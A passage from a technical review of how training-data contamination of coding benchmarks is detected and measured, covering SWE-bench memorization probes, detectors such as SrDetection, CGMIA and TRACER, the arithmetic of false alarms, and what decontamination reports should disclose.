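The formula can be tried on SWE-rebench's results. GPT-4.1 passed 31.1% of the January tasks and 26.7% of the March–April tasks, a fall of 4.4 points. The December version of DeepSeek-V3, which is older than both sets, rose by 2.8 points, from 19.1% to 21.9%. The formula therefore estimates GPT-4.1's leakage at 7.2 points. Yet OpenAI gave June 2024 as GPT-4.1's cutoff, so it should not have seen the January tasks either. Each set has only about a hundred tasks, so a few that happened to suit one model could produce the whole difference. DeepSeek, the control, is also the weaker model, and Zhang and Stadie warn that a weak control can exaggerate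 leakage.

A third approach is to reword the problems. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and the drop in accuracy on problems published after the training cutoff largely disappeared. If the drop had occurred because newer problems were harder, it should have remained after rewriting. The result therefore suggests that models had memorised something about the original wording.

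A date check can miss contamination in a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues had a model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers and tested eight models on them. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher on papers from after the cutoff. When the models instead had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, most did worse on the later papers, by up to about 5 points. The papers were as likely to be in the training data in both tests, but only the fill-in questions kept the papers' wording.

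Researchers also use dates to validate detectors. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that its contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower, in the median, for benchmark editions released after a model's training cutoff. This difference supports the detector only if the newer editions did not differ in other ways that affect the score.

### What models recalled of SWE-bench Verified

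Another way to look for contamination is to give a model too little of a problem to determine the task and check whether it still produces the reference solution. Matton and colleagues did this with partial HumanEval prompts on an unnamed commercial system, and the output matched the reference solution exactly.

OpenAI ran a much larger test before it stopped using SWE-bench Verified. For every task, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for details they might have memorized. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference solution and tests, and 15 turns in which to vary its prompts. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer.

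OpenAI reports that every model reproduced parts of some tasks, and it prints one example for each. They are not equally good evidence:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a task from Django. It returned the correct change to two patterns that check usernames, including the file and the line numbers. Nobody could work out line numbers from an identifier, so it must have trained on the fix or a copy of it.
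- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a hint that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the right method and the new condition, which also covers a missing password, although the hint did not mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 placed the condition above two existing lines, and the real fix has it below them.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy package Astropy word for word. The fix had deleted those lines. They were therefore in the project before the fix, and Claude could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

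OpenAI's account doesn't include how many tasks each model recalled, so readers can't tell from it how much of a score came from memory. The best sign that memory affected scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 could have learned that from the release notes, which still reveal part of the solution.

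Faulty tests were OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark, and they would be a problem even for a model with no contamination. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | Tests for the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names |
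| Tests cover things the description omits | 18.8% | Tests for the mathematics package SymPy cover three bugs, and the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

As on SWE-Bench Pro, tests that expect the function name used in the original fix penalise a model that solves the problem in its own way and favour one that has memorised the fix.

The same probes found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later stopped recommending that benchmark too, but because of broken tasks rather than contamination.

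### Finding the buggy file without the code

Some models may use what they remember without reciting it. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the text of an issue, without the project's code, and asked which files the fix would change. In a second test, the models also received a list of the project's files.

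For comparison, the researchers used SWE-rebench tasks from after the models' training and 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs. The BeetleBox issues came from five popular Python projects outside SWE-bench, and one of the researchers replaced any that were too vague. These are the results for Claude 3.5:

| Benchmark | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
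|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably trained on the benchmark's tasks. The first column supports this, since naming every file from the issue alone should be very hard. But the gap is much smaller for finding at least one file, and when given a file list, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Finding every file is easier when a fix changes only one, and the study does not compare how many files the fixes changed.

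The projects differ too. A model that has read a lot about Django may know where it keeps its login code without having seen any particular fix. The researchers argue that such knowledge should carry over to other popular projects, but Django may be better known than, for example, PostHog, one of the BeetleBox projects. New issues from SWE-bench's own 12 projects would be a better control. A model would do worse on these than on the benchmark's issues if it remembered the fixes, but not if it knew only the projects.

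### SrDetection

Membership inference is the general name for methods that estimate whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Most rely on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)).

A low value can mean that the model has seen the text, but also that the text is ordinary. Any fixed limit will therefore flag simple programs and miss unusual ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SrDetection*, avoid choosing a limit by comparing each benchmark item with altered versions of itself:

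1. A language model writes ten variants of the item. It renames the functions and variables and replaces the example tests, but leaves the logic alone.
2. The detector computes the perplexity of the original and of every variant.
3. It flags the item as leaked if the original has the lowest perplexity of the eleven.

In one example, the detector flagged the function `shipWithinDays` because its perplexity was 1.71, below the range of 2.03 to 2.76 for its ten variants.

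When a commercial model does not return token probabilities, the detector gives it the first part of each version and measures how many 7-grams of the model's continuation also occur in the actual rest of that version. It flags the item if the original has the highest overlap.

Li and colleagues tested the method by training two open models further on half of a set of problems from APPS, mixed with five times as much web text. The detector then had to tell the trained half from the other, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time:

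| Passes over the data | Qwen2.5-7B, probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B, text only | Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 54.6% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 66.2% | 82.4% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 84.5% | 78.6% |

After one training pass, the text-only version was barely better than guessing. The version that used probabilities did well, but the test was easier than real use. Before training, Li and colleagues had removed every problem whose original was already the easiest version for the model. They wanted to exclude problems the model might have seen, but this also removed every problem on which the detector would have given a false alarm. Of the benchmark's 10,000 problems, only 2,112 remained for Qwen and 4,412 for Llama.

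False alarms may be common on ordinary problems. If all eleven versions were equally natural, the original would be easiest 9% of the time by chance. A programmer's own names are often more natural than a model's substitutes, which would raise that rate. Li and colleagues applied the detector to published models. For the Qwen2.5 models, it flagged 5% to 15% of MBPP, which is close to the chance rate, and 92% to 98% of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that use many code packages.

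They interpret the second figure as leakage that text-overlap searches would miss. However, the text-only version also flagged 50% of BigCodeBench for CodeLlama-7B, which Meta released in August 2023, ten months before BigCodeBench came out. Unless those tasks reuse older public code, most of these flags must be false.

### CGMIA

CGMIA, the detector in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, examines the programs a model writes. A model that has trained on a problem tends to produce code closer to the reference solution, even when it does not copy that solution. One MBPP problem asks for the first digit of n factorial. Before finetuning, DeepSeek-Coder returned the first digit of n itself. After finetuning on a set that included the problem, it computed the factorial and stripped off digits as the reference solution does, but renamed the variable `fact` to `fac` and added a check for negative numbers.

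Nobody outside a company can compare its model before and after training, so CGMIA learns the signs of exposure from a stand-in, called a shadow model:

1. The researchers finetune an open model on some of a benchmark's problems and hold others back, so they know which ones it has seen.
2. The shadow model writes five programs for each problem.
3. For each program they record whether it passes the tests, its perplexity, and two measures of its similarity to the reference solution. They also turn the programs and the reference solution into vectors with CodeBERT, a model trained on code.
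4. A small neural network learns from these features to separate seen problems from unseen ones.
5. The model under suspicion writes its own five programs for each problem, and the network estimates whether it has seen the problem. It flags the problem if "seen" is the more probable label.

The researchers tested this on eight benchmarks with four models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, half of the problems leaked in each case. They then tried harder conditions:

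| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and target are the same kind of model | 82–92% | 83–89% |
| Shadow and target are different models | 73–81% | 68–77% |
| StarCoder-3B, after a check for earlier contamination | 67% | 65% |
| StarCoder-7B, 108 APPS problems known to be in its pretraining data | 59–64% | 65–69% |

The second row is closer to the case of a commercial model, whose design is secret. The last row is the only test on leaks that happened naturally, and its result is less encouraging than the recall suggests. The comparison group was another 108 APPS problems with no known leak. A precision of about 60% means that the detector also flagged roughly 40% of these comparison problems, although some of them may have leaked without anyone noticing.

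In practice, CGMIA has no version of the model from before any contamination to compare with. A capable model that works out the obvious solution itself will pass the tests and write code close to the reference, just like a model that has memorized the solution. This is most likely on short problems with only one natural answer.

### What a positive or a negative result establishes

If a model recites a detail that it could not have inferred, it trained on some text containing that detail. That text may have been the project's code or release notes rather than the benchmark, and the recitation does not measure how much training on it raised the model's score.

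A detector's flag is weak evidence that a particular problem leaked, especially when few problems have. Suppose 16 of HumanEval's 164 problems leaked and a detector performs as CGMIA did on StarCoder-7B. It would flag about 11 of the leaked problems and 62 of the clean ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. A large difference in flag rates between models or benchmarks is more useful, provided the detector's false alarm rate is the same for both. Even then, an evaluator has to compare scores to estimate how much contamination inflated them.

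Negative results are harder to use because a model can gain from a semantic duplicate without being able to recite anything. CodeLlama 13B solved 81% of HumanEval after training on reworded problems, and Olmo 3 improved even on MBPP problems that had no planted duplicate. Either model could fail to reproduce the original text when asked for it. SrDetection would probably miss such training as well, because the original wording would be no more familiar to the model than the variants. The CGMIA paper acknowledges that its method may miss solutions that were rewritten before training.

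Comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff can detect gains from reworded problems, since the model does not have to recite anything. This works only if the later problems are not also rewordings of older ones. Exercises such as flattening a nested list were common long before any benchmark included them, and new contest problems often reuse the method of old ones. A model trained on enough of these will do well on both sides of its cutoff, so the comparison cannot distinguish it from an uncontaminated model.

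## How contamination tests are checked

A contamination search can flag a training item that has nothing to do with the benchmark, and it can miss one that gives a problem away. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real duplicates. Recall is the share of real duplicates that the search flags. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

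which is high only if both are high.

Researchers can check a search for duplicates by labelling some of its pairs by hand, by planting duplicates and counting how many it finds, or by running it on clean data, where every flag is a false alarm. Measuring precision by hand takes fairly little work, because someone only has to read some of the flagged pairs. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed duplicates are scattered among a huge number of unread pairs.

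Suppose a search flags 1,000 of 100,000 pairs, and a hand check suggests that 900 of the flags are right. A labeller reads 200 of the other 99,000 pairs and finds two duplicates. At that rate, the search would have missed 990 duplicates, giving it a recall of 48%. But with only two found, the true recall could plausibly be from 20% to 77%.

### TRACER's hand-labelled pairs

Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 labelled pairs, each made up of a benchmark problem and a finetuning example. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. The examples came from CodeAlpaca, Magicoder and Evol-CodeAlpaca, for which a language model rewrote CodeAlpaca's exercises to make them harder and more varied. For each of the nine combinations of benchmark and finetuning set, the researchers drew 60 test pairs at random from the candidate pairs, plus 25 more for tuning.

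Two of the researchers labelled every pair separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, their Cohen's kappa was 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the share of pairs on which the labellers agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. With this mix of labels, e is about 0.36, so a kappa of 0.81 means that they agreed on about 88% of pairs. With GPT-5 as its judge, TRACER gave 59 of the 540 pairs (11%) a different label from the final one. It therefore matched the final labels about as often as the labellers had matched each other, and the test could hardly register any further improvement.

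The researchers compared TRACER with BM25 keyword search, the program-similarity method that Riddell and colleagues used on The Stack, and Yang, Chiang and colleagues' LLM Decontaminator, which uses a language model to check the closest matches. These tools only classify a pair as contaminated or not, so the researchers merged TRACER's three contaminated grades for the comparison.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
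|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Program similarity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| BM25 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

LLM Decontaminator has low recall partly because the test defines contamination broadly. Of the 265 contaminated pairs, 128 share only their logic. In one of them, the first task is to check whether a file name is valid and the second is to validate an email address. A stricter tool would reasonably classify these tasks as unrelated. A detector that found every pair in the two stricter grades and flagged nothing else would have a recall of only 52% on this test and an F1 of 0.68. But LLM Decontaminator flagged only about 45 pairs, so it found at most a third of the 137 pairs in the stricter grades, and the broad definition cannot explain all of its misses.

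The test also gives high scores to tools that flag pairs indiscriminately, because about half of its pairs are contaminated. A program that flagged every pair would have an F1 of 0.66, higher than BM25 or program similarity. Di and colleagues chose the cut-offs for both methods by maximising F1 on the tuning pairs. A very low cut-off flags every pair, so the tuning should have found cut-offs that scored at least as well as flagging everything. The poor scores may therefore have more to do with how well the cut-offs worked on new pairs than with the methods themselves.

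TRACER's measured recall is probably too high. The test pairs all scored above 0.5 with the same embedding model that TRACER uses for filtering, so the test excluded any duplicate that this model places far from the benchmark problem. The researchers acknowledge that rare or very indirect duplicates may be underrepresented.

TRACER's accuracy also depends on the judge model and the data. When it had to choose among all four labels, its F1 was 0.91 with GPT-5, 0.81 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.78 with gpt-oss-120b and 0.72 with Qwen3-14B. With GPT-5, F1 ranged from 0.99 on HumanEval and CodeAlpaca to 0.77 on MBPP and Evol-CodeAlpaca. A developer who uses TRACER with a cheaper judge or on another corpus cannot assume it will match the published accuracy.

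### Cut-offs and trivial tasks

Any method that produces a similarity score needs a cut-off, and lowering it finds more duplicates but also causes more false alarms. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) notes that developers choose the cut-off by experiment, since no theory gives the best balance. The pairs used for tuning should be separate from the pairs used for testing, because otherwise the cut-off will fit the quirks of the test pairs and the test will overstate the method's accuracy.

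Di and colleagues found that cut-offs on embedding similarity alone did much worse than the full TRACER pipeline, which had an F1 of 0.91 on the four labels. Using three tuned limits (0.86, 0.75 and 0.71) to separate the four labels gave an F1 of 0.37, and using a single limit to separate contaminated from uncontaminated gave 0.58. When they removed the step that rewrites the task descriptions, TRACER's F1 on the four labels fell to 0.72.

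The right balance between precision and recall depends on what happens to a flagged item. Deleting a few hundred harmless files from a large corpus has almost no effect, so Savenkov chose recall over precision. Someone who reports what share of a benchmark is contaminated, or drops the flagged problems from it, needs high precision. According to Ai2's report *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers set their cut-off by reading many matches. They also matched questions, answers and passages separately, and relied mostly on the questions. Reading matches is a sensible way to choose a cut-off, but it gives outsiders no error rate.

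Removing TRACER's screen for trivial tasks lowered precision from 0.91 to 0.75 and recall from 0.90 to 0.74. The screen only removes flags, so it cannot find more duplicates. It can still raise recall because these figures are averages over all four labels, including "unrelated", and the screen moves pairs back to that label. This helps only if the human labellers also put trivial pairs there. For example, they labelled filtering a list to keep only integers and filtering out odd numbers as unrelated, although GPT-5 identified shared logic. Much of the screen's benefit therefore comes from matching the labellers' judgement of what counts as trivial. A tool without such a screen would score lower on these pairs even if it recognised the similarity correctly.

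### Checking an LLM judge

Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. The table gives the share of each kind of pair that the judge accepted as a duplicate:

| Human label | Should count? | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or equivalent | Yes | 100% | at least 96% |
| Benchmark task is a special case of the training task | Yes | 69.6% | 83.5% |
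| Training task covers only part of the benchmark task | No | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related technique only | No | 0% | – |
| Unrelated | No | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge recognised restatements almost perfectly but missed 30.4% of the Codeforces special cases and 16.5% of the MBPP ones. The researchers conclude that their contamination figures are lower bounds.

The samples are small. The judge missed seven of the 23 special-case pairs from Codeforces, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%. It wrongly accepted none of the 23 unrelated Codeforces pairs, but a judge that wrongly accepted one pair in ten would still have a 9% chance of getting all 23 right. The researchers also ran the judge ten times on each pair and found it fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 on Codeforces and 0.90 on MBPP, though a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

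### When real duplicates are rare

The effect of a 5.5% false alarm rate depends on what share of the candidates are real duplicates. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 candidates, finds 80% of the real duplicates (roughly in line with the table), and wrongly accepts 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

If 40% of 10,000 candidates are real duplicates, the judge correctly flags 3,200 of the 4,000. It also wrongly flags 330 of the other 6,000, so its precision is 91% (3,200 of 3,530 flags). If only 5% are real duplicates, it correctly flags 400 of 500 and wrongly flags about 522 of the other 9,500, which lowers its precision to 43%. At 1%, its precision is 13%.

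TRACER's precision would also fall if a smaller share of the pairs were real duplicates. Its precision and recall on the 540 pairs imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 275 unrelated pairs, or 6.6%. With 5% real duplicates instead of half, its precision would be about 42% instead of 93%. The candidate pool probably contains a much smaller share of duplicates than the test set. Di and colleagues found that only 13,489 of the pool's 171,654 pairs had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.9. If half the pool were contaminated, and more than 90% of the contaminated pairs scored above 0.6 as in the tuning set, more than 77,000 pairs would score above 0.6. Unless a very large number score above 0.9, the nine combinations must differ greatly in size, with the largest containing few duplicates.

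In *LessLeak-Bench*, an extreme case, programmers confirmed only 29% of the pairs that MinHash had flagged, even though MinHash had wrongly flagged only about three in every billion pairs it covered. The programmers' check made the published figures usable, because *LessLeak-Bench* reports both the automatic and the confirmed counts, but it couldn't find the duplicates that MinHash had missed.

If the error rates are known, an evaluator can correct a measured share for them:

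true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate).

On MBPP, the judge of Spiesberger and colleagues accepted 40% of the candidates from the closest 0.1% as duplicates. If its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5.5%, the true share of duplicates would be 46%. The finding that Olmo 3's data contains many MBPP duplicates therefore holds despite false alarms.

The Codeforces finding is less secure. The judge read up to 234,000 pairs (468 problems, five datasets, 100 candidates from each), and the pipeline confirmed 1,150, or about 0.5%. Its false alarm rate there must have been below 0.5%, but even a rate that low could matter, because one accepted pair is enough to make a problem count as contaminated. For a problem with no real duplicates, the chance of at least one false alarm among m candidates is

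1 − (1 − a)^m,

where a is the false alarm rate per pair. With 500 candidates, a rate of 0.1% gives a 39% chance, and a rate of 0.3% gives 78%. The study's headline figure for Codeforces is 75.9%.

The researchers had a stronger model reread every flagged pair to remove false alarms, which should help a lot, but the hand-labelled check covers only the first judge. About 176 of the pairs (15.3%) are nearly word for word and so beyond dispute, but they could cover at most 38% of the problems. The rest of the 75.9% depends on paraphrases, translations and, mostly, different problems with the same algorithm, where judges make more mistakes. False alarms among these pairs push the figure up, while the judge's misses and the use of only a 1% sample of the pretraining data push it down. The published checks are too small to determine which effect is larger.

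The same arithmetic applies to the two small classifiers that Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned on the judge's labels and suggest as a first step towards a corpus filter. The MBPP classifier had a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 89.3% on 560 pairs, a quarter of them duplicates. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 non-duplicates, or 0.7%. At the same false alarm rate, only about 5% of its flags would be correct on a whole corpus where 4 in 10,000 items duplicate a given problem. The false alarm rate would probably be lower there, because randomly chosen items are easier to reject than close matches, but developers would still need to run an embedding search before the classifier.

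### Replaying published filters

Spiesberger and colleagues also applied the filters that AI companies describe in their reports to the duplicates that their own search had confirmed. The table shows the share that each filter would have removed:

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
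| Claude Opus 4.5's full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at a similarity of 0.8, with a 13-gram check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone tools | – | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings | – | 0.20% |
| All of them together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures are recall, measured against a broad definition. Most of the Codeforces pairs are different problems with the same algorithm, which filters that compare wording aren't meant to catch. But the filters also missed some close copies. If every Codeforces pair they removed was nearly word for word, all the filters together found 71% of such pairs, and otherwise they found fewer. On MBPP, where 2.2% of the pairs are nearly word for word, they found at most about a quarter of those.

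The figures understate how well the filters work on raw data, because some of Olmo 3's data had already been filtered. *Olmo 3* describes how the developers searched the later pretraining data for every benchmark used in their evaluations and removed the matches. They concentrated on this stage because memorisation seems to be strongest near the end of training. The replay can therefore count only the duplicates that this earlier filter missed.

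A fair test of a filter's recall requires the raw corpus or a log of what the developer deleted. Suppose a raw corpus contains 60 verbatim copies and 40 paraphrases of benchmark problems. A 13-gram filter removes the 60 copies, so its recall is 60%. If a researcher later searches the cleaned corpus, finds the 40 paraphrases and runs the same filter on them, it removes none, and its recall appears to be zero.

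The survivor effect doesn't explain everything. The replayed Olmo 3 pipeline still removed 5.83% of the Codeforces pairs, so some of the data had evidently not been checked against Codeforces by that filter before. The replay is good evidence that these filters miss most semantic duplicates, but weak evidence of what share of all duplicates they catch.

### Planted duplicates

Planting duplicates in the data lets researchers check a search for contamination, because they know exactly how many duplicates it should find. Planting can also test methods that try to undo the effects of contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) tests such methods, mostly on general-knowledge benchmarks. It mixes benchmark items into ordinary finetuning data, with each item appearing one, three or five times, and trains a clean model on the same number of examples without them. A successful correction should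 bring the contaminated model's score back to the clean model's.

To test a search, a developer would add altered benchmark problems to a copy of the corpus and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80 of 100, its true recall is probably between 71% and 87%. The result applies only to the kinds of alteration tested, so renamed variables, reworded descriptions and translations into other programming languages each need their own count. The added problems also need realistic surroundings, since a search that compares whole files can find a solution that is alone in its file but miss the same solution in a long file. They should be added before deduplication and other preprocessing, which may change or discard them.

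How researchers make the planted examples can decide a test's result. Yang, Chiang and colleagues kept only rewordings that an overlap search did not flag, so such a search is bound to do badly on them, and the set cannot show how often paraphrases occur naturally. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly rejected any synthetic MBPP solution that was too close to an earlier one. Embedding similarity then usually separated their synthetic duplicates from other pairs better than measures of shared words did, partly because of this selection.

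Planted items written by a language model may have a recognisable style or leave out odd cases, such as the wrong solution to the cake-eating game in Olmo 3's data. The best test set would combine planted items with natural duplicates that people found by hand.

*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) showed that a developer could evade the detection methods of that time by deliberately training on reworded benchmark items.

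### Clean data

A contamination test run on clean data should find nothing, so anything it flags is a false alarm. Data can be clean because it was published after a model's training set, and *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* used only data of this kind. The paper acknowledges that any choice of clean datasets is somewhat arbitrary, so it reports every evaluation that was run, including internal ones, which makes it harder to select only favorable controls.

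Private code can also be used to estimate the false alarm rate. Savenkov's unpublished files gave a rough rate of 0.22% for a 13-gram search. But almost half of the training data left after filtering was PHP by volume, and only 5.1% was Python. A corpus of Python exercises would contain many more short functions like those in HumanEval, so its false alarm rate could be quite different.

Whether a flag on clean data is a false alarm also depends on how a duplicate is defined. Riddell and colleagues found matches to HumanEval in The Pile, which is older than the benchmark. All of these matches are false alarms if contamination means copying, but many are correct if it includes any program that solves the same task.

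A bad test can also look good because of the clean data it is checked on. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) studied this with detectors that look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. For each model, the study took up to 1,000 texts the model had trained on and up to 1,000 it had not, from the same dataset, and measured how often a detector ranked a seen text as more suspicious than an unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. On the pretraining datasets the paper highlights, the averages ranged from 49.0% to 53.3%. On one finetuning dataset, the best measure reached 99.4%.

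They then took the seen and unseen texts from different domains, such as scientific papers and source code. A detector could now do very well or very badly, depending mainly on which domain was easier for the model to predict. A test on old web text and new scientific papers might therefore show high accuracy even if the detector only distinguished web text from papers. For the same reason, the clean data used to check a corpus search should match the suspect data in language, length and kind of code.

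Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and concluded that six of the eight assumptions behind detection methods can fail. Searching the training data was the only approach that required no assumption about how a model behaves, but it works only if the developer discloses the data and lets others read it. They checked ten leading models in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed the training data. Di and colleagues later cited this review on the difficulty of telling contamination from ordinary learning, and restricted TRACER to data they could search.

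### What a decontamination report should state

Some developers now describe their contamination checks in detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an 8-gram search of all its training data for 208 benchmarks. It reports that at most 0.026% of the documents in any source matched, names the two sources where removal was unfinished, and notes that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. *FLUX* (2026) reports that 243 of about 62 million documents (0.0004%) matched one of nine benchmarks, and gives the number of affected test items. The lower percentage does not necessarily mean a cleaner corpus, because the two projects looked for different benchmarks with different rules. Without error rates, neither report's counts can be used to estimate the remaining contamination.

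A report that let readers make that estimate would state:

- which benchmarks the developers searched for, in which versions, and whether they compared prompts, reference solutions, tests or all of these
- which data they searched, including synthetic and reinforcement learning data, and what they left out or had not finished. The ZebraLogic copies in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement learning set.
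- what counts as a duplicate, with a few borderline pairs and the decision on each
- the exact settings: n and the way of splitting text into tokens, the embedding model and cut-off, the judge model and its full prompt, and the separate pairs on which the developers tuned them
- the number of candidates, flags, confirmed duplicates and removed items for each benchmark and data source. Weerawardhena and colleagues do part of this by giving separate results for exact matches, 8-grams, embeddings and an LLM judge.
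- precision on a random sample of flags, with the sample size, who labelled it and how often the labellers agreed
- recall on planted duplicates, separately for each kind of alteration, and what a sample of unflagged pairs contained
- the false alarm rate on clean data of the same kind
- how the developers treated matches that were probably accidental, such as the PHP idiom behind many of Savenkov's deletions
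- a log of every deletion with the file, the matching passage and the benchmark problem, so that others can check the decisions and replay new filters on what the old one removed
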